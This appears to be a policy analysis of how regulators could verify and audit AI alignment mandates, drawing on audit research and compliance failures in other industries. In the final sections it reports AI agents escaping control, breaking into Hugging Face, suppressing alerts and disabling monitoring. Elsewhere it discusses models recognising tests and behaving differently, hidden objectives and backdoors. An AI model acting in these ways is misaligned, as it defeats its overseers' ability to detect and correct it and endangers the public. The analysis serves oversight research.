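| Re-running segments | Declared data, code and reward, and the whole step | The random choice and the computers that repeat the work | Research on models of up to 7 billion parameters |
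| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same as re-running segments | The cryptography | Research on fine-tuning of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Attestation | The same, and which model is in service | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the chips | Chips on sale, attested training shown on GPT-2 |
| FlexHEGs | All five, for chips that have the device | The design, the factories and the enclosure | Proposal |
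| Compute accounting | No large undeclared run | That the list of chips is complete | Inspections possible now, automated methods still in research |

### Checking a ban on grading the chain of thought

Consider a strict version of a rule that some developers already follow voluntarily: no reward may depend on the chain of thought. Let $r(x,c,y)$ be the reward for a task $x$ when the model reasons in text $c$ and gives the output $y$. The developer complies if

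$$r(x,c,y) = r(x,c',y)$$

for every task, every output and every pair of reasoning texts $c$ and $c'$. An inspector can test this by swapping the reasoning, keeping the output the same and seeing whether the reward changes. One change is enough to prove a violation. If the reward never changes, the inspector has learned only about the cases tried.

The check of declared code and rewards works fairly well here, because the inspector can read the code that passes text to the grader. It would probably catch large accidents. If an error affects 8% of episodes, as Anthropic's larger one did, a random sample of 50 episodes would include at least one affected episode 98% of the time. For an error that affects 1 episode in 10,000, the inspector would need to sample about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding it. Since these mistakes usually come from how a particular training environment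 is set up, checking every environment once would be better than sampling episodes.

A ban has no step to complete, so nothing corresponds directly to the "whole of the required step". The developer has to comply in every environment for the entire run and in all later training. Shavit's idea of committing to the data beforehand is also hard to apply, because in much reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data as it goes.

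A claim that something happened is easier to support than a claim that it never did. A developer can support the claim that it trained on the sample documents with a true record of that training, but it needs a complete record of everything that shaped the model to show that no reward ever depended on the reasoning. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the same difficulty with data, since a developer could train on a private collection first and on the permitted collection afterwards. Even a record that passes inspection may be inconclusive. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance of a proof of learning. A plausible training history without the forbidden data is therefore weak evidence that the data was not used.

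A rule that only bans rewards that depend on the chain of thought would also leave a loophole. Employees could read the model's reasoning, keep only the episodes in which it looks innocent, and train the model to imitate those. This would teach the model much the same thing as rewarding innocent-looking reasoning. The rule would have to cover the selection of training data as well, and the inspector would have to examine decisions that staff made before the run began.

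Outsiders might also look for traces in the model's behaviour. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) studies whether an auditor can tell that a company uses customers' uploaded documents as a signal in reinforcement learning. The auditor uploads documents, gives feedback, and looks for statistical signs of this use in the trained model. The auditor needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to words, which companies may restrict. Nobody has shown that this works for graded reasoning, and finding no trace wouldn't prove that the developer had complied.

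A regulator could still enforce most of the rule. It could require developers to list every training environment, keep the code and records, and let inspectors test any environment they choose. This would catch violations caused by carelessness, as the known ones were. To catch deliberate violations, the regulator would rely heavily on employees to report them.

### Trade secrets and the limits of a record

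If a developer passes every check, the regulator knows that the developer followed the required steps, but not that the model is aligned. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction and say that showing a technical rule achieves its purpose requires a separate analysis. The *Princess* exploded even though all its required guards were fitted, and a complete record of anti-scheming training would likewise not show whether the model was honest.

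Developers object that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Their data, settings and reward code are valuable to competitors, and a leak of the weights would give away the model itself. The objection doesn't apply to the required technique, which the law has to describe publicly, but it may apply to the rest of the training run. Cryptography can protect only part of that. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training can hide the data but not the training process, because the checking procedure contains a description of that process.

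Shavit's answer is a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides trust. The developer first hands over only hashes of its records. Later it loads the records into the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen training segments and reports whether they passed. The inspector never sees the raw data. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" between countries. Setting it up should be easier between a company and its own government, which can set the conditions by law.

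A regulator that collected several developers' records in one place would create an obvious target for thieves, so the records should stay with the developers and inspectors should examine them there. To check the chain-of-thought rule, a few inspectors would still have to read the reward code, and the law should penalise them if they pass it on.

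## Checking the finished model and the company

Auditors can use a training record to confirm that a developer took the required steps, but people outside the company mostly care about how the model behaves. Auditors can study that directly by testing the finished model and examining the company that runs it. How much they learn depends heavily on what the developer lets them see.

### Levels of access

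Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted access into levels, taking most of the names from software testing:

| Level | What the auditor can use | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and the model's answers | Failures that are common, or that a tester thinks to provoke |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Harmful answers that the model nearly gave |
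| White-box | The weights and everything the network computes, with permission to train it further | Rare failures, and abilities that the model doesn't normally show |
| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents and the developer's own test results | Skipped steps, badly designed rewards and ignored warnings |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, because this gives testers concrete evidence about the particular system and lets them easily repeat their questions. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but a model that can recognise a test could behave differently during one. Black-box access is still a sensible minimum, since documents alone can't show how a model turned out.

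Testers who can only query a model can miss a lot, though. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which querying proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Testers also can't separate the model from the filters around it. A developer could put a good filter in front of a badly misaligned model and pass the same tests as a developer with an aligned one. The difference might appear only when the company's own staff used the model without the filter.

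An auditor with white-box access can search for prompts that produce harmful answers instead of guessing at them. The model's gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output, so a program can repeatedly adjust a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely. The auditor can also train the model a little further. If a dangerous ability appears quickly, it was probably already dormant in the model. The same experiment could measure how much extra training undoes an alignment technique.

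Developers worry that auditors with this much access would leak the weights. One solution in the paper is to let auditors run any analysis on the model without being able to copy its weights.

As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside audits of the leading models had relied on queries and a few documents. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is more plausible for performance than for alignment, because the code contains the rewards that may have trained a model to hide what it was doing.

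### Searching for a hidden objective

In a blind auditing exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams search for it. Whether a team found the objective depended on how much access it had. A law that only guarantees auditors the right to query a model could therefore lead to a clean report on a model with a serious flaw.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about whether auditors can certify that a model has no hidden objective. The researchers had planted this one, so they could tell whether a team was right. An auditor who finds nothing in a real model can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the search missed it. A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident during training.

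More exercises of this kind could measure how often auditors miss a flaw. To be 95% confident that an auditing method misses fewer than one planted flaw in ten, a regulator would need to see it succeed on 29 different models in a row. A method that missed one in ten would do that just under 5% of the time ($0.9^{29}$). Four teams working on one model provide far less evidence. The regulator should also include some models without a planted flaw, to catch auditors who raise false alarms.

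### How many tests would be enough

The same arithmetic applies to testing one model many times. To find the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible after $n$ independent tests without a failure, set the chance of that result, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5% and take logarithms:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

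Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 3,000 scenarios needed for the sample performance standard's limit of 1 in 1,000.

That limit is far too weak for a catastrophe, though it may be good enough for a failure that wastes an hour of a customer's time. Suppose a model performs 100 million high-stakes tasks a year, any of which could cause a catastrophe. To keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 0.1%, the failure rate has to be below 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 billion tests without a failure. At one cent each, the tests would cost $3 billion, six times as much as the sample technique.

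Testers can get by with fewer tests if they choose situations in which the model is more likely to fail. If a failure were 1,000 times as likely in the test as in ordinary use, 300 million tests would be enough, at a cost of $3 million. But the testers would have to know that the factor was 1,000 rather than 10, and they can't easily measure it for a failure nobody has seen.

A regulator also has to limit how many times a developer can retake a test. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 still has a 5% chance of completing a test of 3,000 trials without a failure. If its developer could take 14 fresh tests of that length, the model would have about a 51% chance of passing at least once.

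Evaluation awareness breaks a more basic assumption, which is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Suppose the model recognises a share $a$ of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests say anything about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, so the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, the testers can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the testers can't rule out any failure rate, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. The testers also don't know $a$.

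Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results are less accurate for systems in which several models act together than for single models, because those systems have more sources of variation.

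### Auditing the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. Independent experts would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using confidential information such as training processes, records of computing allocation and interviews with staff. Auditing the company makes sense for alignment because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

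The proposal rates audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, an audit of compliance with an alignment mandate would depend partly on the developer's honesty.

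An audit's conclusions can also be correct at first but become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The proposal would have findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held, and would add reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum fines as in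 New York. A frontier developer could afford to pay these fines every year, although the publicity would probably hurt it more.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, whose final text is in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. These auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The law explicitly doesn't require developers to use them.

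The incentive to be audited under one of the law's standards comes from the courts. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers far more, by making courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

The second law sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes rules on independence. For example, auditors may not evaluate their own work or any work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. The most useful provision for alignment requires the report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or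 access available to the auditor. Readers could tell an audit based on a few thousand queries from one that included the weights and the training code. However, the auditor gives this report to the company, whereas Illinois requires the company to publish a version of it.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices.

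*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, defends California's general approach. It describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in a policy that doesn't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The report calls this a critical first step and says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

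This is a good argument for gathering evidence before requiring a technique. But so far California has mostly trusted developers, since none of them has to let an auditor check whether it follows its framework.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with them. The legislation he proposes has five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessment, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development.

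Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that these evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models. Their biggest advantage in checking alignment may be access to records of ordinary work. A model writing code for the company's engineers has less reason to suspect a test than one facing an evaluator's invented scenario. Reading a random sample of that work partly avoids evaluation awareness, though a model might behave well because it expects someone to read the logs.

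For now, the developers set most of the terms of outside evaluations. In early October they were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The developers feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

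Developers reasonably fear exposing trade secrets, but the same facts can be the main evidence of a risk. If a model learned to deceive because of a particular reward, other developers and regulators most need to know about that reward. A law could let the developer redact the public version of the report while the regulator gets the full one.

Evaluators also depend on developers for resources. To investigate the Hugging Face break-in, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A law requiring such investigations would also have to specify who pays for the computing.

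### Whistleblowers

Employees can know things that no outsider would think to ask about. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), both suspected they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

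Whoever is right about the dismissals, this kind of fear would make a mandate harder to enforce. If 50 employees know that their company skipped a required technique, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 39%.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes. Illinois bars developers from using contracts or company policies to stop covered employees from disclosing violations of its act, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report problems internally. AB 1405 similarly protects auditors' staff who report that their employer is breaking the audit rules.

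The Illinois act protects employees who reveal violations of it, but at present skipping an alignment technique is a violation only if the developer promised in its framework to use it. If the law required the technique, every omission would be a violation, so an employee who revealed one would be protected. An engineer could also recognise an omission without judging how dangerous the model was.

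### Whether a good test would make a mandate unnecessary

Critics of technique mandates can argue that the government should test the model and leave the method to the developer. A developer could then use the $40 million alternative to the $500 million technique, or a method nobody has thought of yet. Testing would also detect cases where a developer applied the technique and then undid its effect with later training. And the regulator wouldn't have to collect records full of trade secrets.

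The argument succeeds for common failures that a model doesn't conceal. A regulator that can measure how often a model invents facts has little reason to care how the developer reduced the rate.

Rare or concealed failures are different, because a flawed model will usually pass. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a model has a serious flaw before anyone tests it, $m$ the chance that a flawed model passes and $g$ the chance that a sound one does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which has passed is flawed is

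$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)g}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models trained without the technique and 1% of models trained with it have the flaw, and that sound models pass 99% of the time.

| Type of flaw | Flawed models that pass | Chance of a flaw after passing, technique not used | Chance of a flaw after passing, record confirms the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
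| Concealed | 95% | 9.6% | 1.0% |

When a flaw is easy to see, the test provides most of the evidence about whether the model has it. But if the model conceals the flaw, passing the test lowers the chance of one only from 10% to 9.6%, while a record that the developer used the technique lowers it to about 1%. A record can also be useful before the model is finished, such as when a company gives an unfinished model access to its computers.

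The whole advantage depends on the technique reducing concealed flaws tenfold, which nobody has shown for a frontier model. Ordinary test scores can't show it, because a technique might only teach models to pass the tests. A more promising approach is for researchers to plant an objective in a model, apply the technique and then check whether the objective remains. They could do this because they would know in advance which situations should bring it out.

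The same exercises could eventually support the critics. If they showed that auditors with full access caught nine in ten concealed flaws, a model that was trained without the technique but passed such an audit would have about a 1.1% chance of a flaw. That is almost as good as the result with the record, and the developer could choose its own method.

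## Compliance on paper without safety in practice

In hollow compliance, a company performs or records a required act without achieving its purpose. Suppose a law requires the $500 million sample technique. A developer trains its model on invented documents but buys the cheapest ones and never checks whether the training changed the model's behavior. The training record is accurate and passes inspection.

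In a case of fraud, by contrast, the record is false, as it would be if a developer skipped the training but signed a statement that it had done it. A bad rule fails even when people follow it carefully, as the requirement for the steamboat safety guard probably did. Inspectors can uncover fraud and a legislature can repeal a bad rule, but hollow compliance continues until somebody changes who does the work, who checks it, or what they gain from doing it well.

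Compliance can become hollow in at least four ways:

1. The measure replaces the aim. If inspectors count training examples, the developer buys more examples instead of better ones.
2. Staff perform steps they don't understand. An engineer who doesn't know why graders must not see a model's reasoning might give them a summary of it.
3. The checker depends on the checked. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to overlook a problem.
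4. The legal minimum becomes the maximum. A developer that used to do more cuts back to what the law requires.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity before the first cut. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied its introduction at eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients before with 3,955 after. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications from 11% to 7%.

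Ontario then tried the checklist on a much larger scale. From July 2010 the province's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference small enough to be chance, and the complication rate hardly changed.

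Ontario's mix of operations doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, even though most were low-risk and a fifth were on eyes. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%, close to the rate in the 2009 study, and it fell only to 1.58% afterward.

Ontario's checklists may have reduced deaths. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the measured difference was real, about 64 fewer patients died in the three months after adoption. But the study does rule out, at least for Ontario, a benefit anywhere near as large as the one reported in 2009.

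One likely explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without using the checklist properly. Hospitals reported their own rates of use, and the provincial rate never fell below 98% after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted figures that high, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients whose checklist was complete. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because a team trying to save a dying patient is more likely to skip items.

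Poor training may also have contributed. Ontario didn't require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Or the 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and the staff it observed may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

The Ontario data give little support to the idea that compulsion itself was the problem. Hospitals adopted the checklist at different times between June 2008 and September 2010, and the early adopters did no better than the late ones. The early adopters weren't acting entirely voluntarily, though, since they were responding to the ministry's plans.

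Some large programmes have had much better results:

- In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell about 23 times as fast each year during the rollout as before it, with no similar improvement among patients who didn't have surgery. The checklist was part of a national safety programme, so it can't take all the credit.
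- In South Carolina, a sustained statewide effort was followed by a 22% fall in deaths, as *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* recounts.
- US veterans' hospitals trained whole surgical teams to hold briefings guided by checklists. Neily, Mills and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at 34 that hadn't yet.

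However, a study of 426 hospitals in 28 European countries, included in the 25-study review *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates.

Most plausibly, a checklist helps when a hospital also works to change how its surgical teams communicate, and a duty to report ticked boxes doesn't produce this work. An alignment law could make the same mistake by counting completed training runs. Urbach and colleagues also point out that nobody had tested the checklist in a randomised trial, although Ontario could feasibly have introduced it at randomly chosen hospitals first.

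### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

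Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly chose half of them for a package of four changes:

1. The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
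3. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate these checks showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The changes cut false passes by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from better incentives and didn't require better auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

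Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the checklist studies. The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the plants received them all together.

The American states' plans for AI audits are uncomfortably similar to Gujarat's old system. Illinois will make large developers hire their own auditors, and California lets auditors accept fees from the companies they assess. California's conflict-of-interest rules are worth having, but Gujarat had rules on auditor qualifications and rotation, and nearly a third of its audits still contained false passes.

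### The Boeing 737 MAX

Checkers depend even more directly on the company they check when they are its employees. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work, partly because it lacks the staff and expertise to do everything itself. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

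A committee of the House of Representatives published the report of its investigation in 2020. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but the design went ahead. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA nevertheless maintained that the aircraft had complied with the certification rules. If so, it met the rules on paper but was still unsafe, with fatal results.

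Fraud was also involved. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The same dependence can lead an employee who feels unable to raise a concern either to keep quiet or to mislead the regulator. An embedded evaluator at an AI company would face similar pressure if the company could end the arrangement at will.

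Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests without inspectors' help by programming its diesel cars to detect a test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted. That was fraud, but an AI model could similarly learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

### How AI companies treat their own frameworks

SB 53 and the EU code both rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves. If a framework is vague, a company can follow it fully without becoming safer.

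*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" about important actions such as pausing development. For the risk of losing control of a model, the one closest to alignment, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards.

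The totals are low partly because of demanding criteria, which one of the researchers had helped design. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored documents rather than conduct, and did their scoring before SB 53 took effect. But their finding about vague language doesn't depend on the criteria. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment, a law requiring the company to keep it will be hard to enforce.

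By July 2026 several frameworks were more complete. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The panel still found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The index used the same four headings as Stelling and colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the headings had differed. The panel criticised Mistral mainly for not publishing a framework. The EU code has companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the F doesn't prove that Mistral broke the code.

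It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. SB 53 includes no systematic check, so an advocacy brief from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), predicts that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

The first public dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level and that the company hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's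 new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI may well have been right about what it meant by the rule, but the company wrote it, interpreted it after a dispute arose, and chose the substitute tests used to decide whether it applied. A regulator that wrote the rule could at least settle its meaning before the release.

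If a law only required a company to have a monitor, one that its models can switch off would satisfy it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had promised the public strict control and constant oversight of such tests, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

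These are allegations, and OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The company also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the break-in. Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

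There is less evidence that companies now do only what the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state AI bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, so the legal minimum is low. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. But some blamed competition, and they might have done the same without any law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI even asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. If OpenAI already plans to pay for such monitoring, it has an interest in making its rivals pay too.

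### Whether a mandate can avoid this

Critics of a mandate can argue from these cases that it would produce certificates and false confidence. A 19-item checklist is about as simple as a safety method gets, and Ontario's hospitals may still have turned it into paperwork. Alignment takes far more judgement. Someone has to decide which training documents are realistic, and whether a better test score means that the model has changed or only that it recognised the test. A law can require developers to follow the steps, but it can't ensure good judgement.

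This objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to the existing process rules. A company's risk plan depends almost entirely on judgement, whereas an inspector can check some of the steps in a required technique. A technique standard is therefore better than a process rule on this point, provided that the checkable steps are the ones that make the technique work.

Hollow compliance would also have to be common to cancel out the benefit of the sample technique. Used properly, the technique brings society a net gain of $500 million per developer. Suppose a share $h$ of developers comply hollowly, each spending $c$ million dollars and achieving nothing. The average net gain per developer, in millions of dollars, is

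$$500(1-h) - ch.$$

If hollow compliance costs as much as real compliance, society breaks even when half of the developers comply hollowly. If hollow compliers spend only $50 million on documents, the break-even share rises to 91%. Cheaper hollow compliance wastes less money, but it will also tempt more developers. The formula leaves out false confidence, which could make the result much worse if governments relaxed other safeguards because every developer had a certificate.

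Changing who picks and pays the auditors is the best-supported remedy. A regulator could charge developers a levy, pay auditors from it and assign them at random. Random checks would also need large penalties. If the regulator rechecks 20% of audits and catches every false one among them, an auditor can expect to profit from lying unless the penalty is more than five times the gain. An auditor who would lose a $2 million contract by being honest would therefore have to face a penalty of over $10 million. Assigning auditors removes much of the temptation to lie, because the developer can't take its business elsewhere. But with few frontier developers and few qualified auditors, the same auditors and developers would keep dealing with each other, and some auditors might hope for a job at a company they audit.

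Gujarat's rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney. Two teams could also check whether a training run included the required step, but they might honestly disagree about whether the finished model is trustworthy. Rechecks therefore suit training records better than judgements about a model's motives.

Unannounced checks could also test whether a developer applies the technique competently. An inspector could plant a known flaw in a small model, ask the developer's ordinary team to apply the required technique in its usual way, and see whether the flaw remained. Careless work would fail this check even if the paperwork was good. The inspector would have to choose the team and date without warning. Otherwise, the developer could assign its best people.

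Incident reports help because they record outcomes rather than compliance steps. California requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to subvert safety controls, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But a developer can report only what it notices. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' break-in from Hugging Face, days later. A company with poor monitoring would report fewer incidents and look safer than a careful rival, so regulators shouldn't treat a low count as a good sign. They could penalise companies for incidents that outsiders discover first but reasonable monitoring would have caught.

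A law could require a named person at the company to certify that the developer applied the technique competently and checked its effect. Being personally responsible would give that person a reason to care whether the technique works. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress took a related step in December 2020 by passing a law that lets the FAA fine supervisors who interfere with the Boeing employees acting for the agency. Since January 2022, the law has also required the FAA to approve each employee Boeing newly selects for this work.

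The blame may fall on someone junior. Prosecutors charged a Boeing technical pilot with fraud over the 737 MAX, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. No senior executive stood trial. The person who signs off on an alignment technique should be an executive who controls the budget and the release date, since an engineer who finds that the training hasn't worked may have no power to delay the model.

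## Keeping the rule current as techniques change

Critics of naming a technique in law argue that developers change their training methods within months, while regulators take years to write or amend a rule. If the critics are right, the law will require developers to use an outdated technique much of the time.

How much this matters depends on how the technique goes out of date. If somebody finds a cheaper method, such as the $40 million alternative, the law wastes money but the models stay as safe as before. If the technique stops working on more capable models, developers pay for protection they no longer get, and the regulator may not notice. A rule can also start to do harm, as an American rule on car air bags did.

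### How far behind a rule would fall

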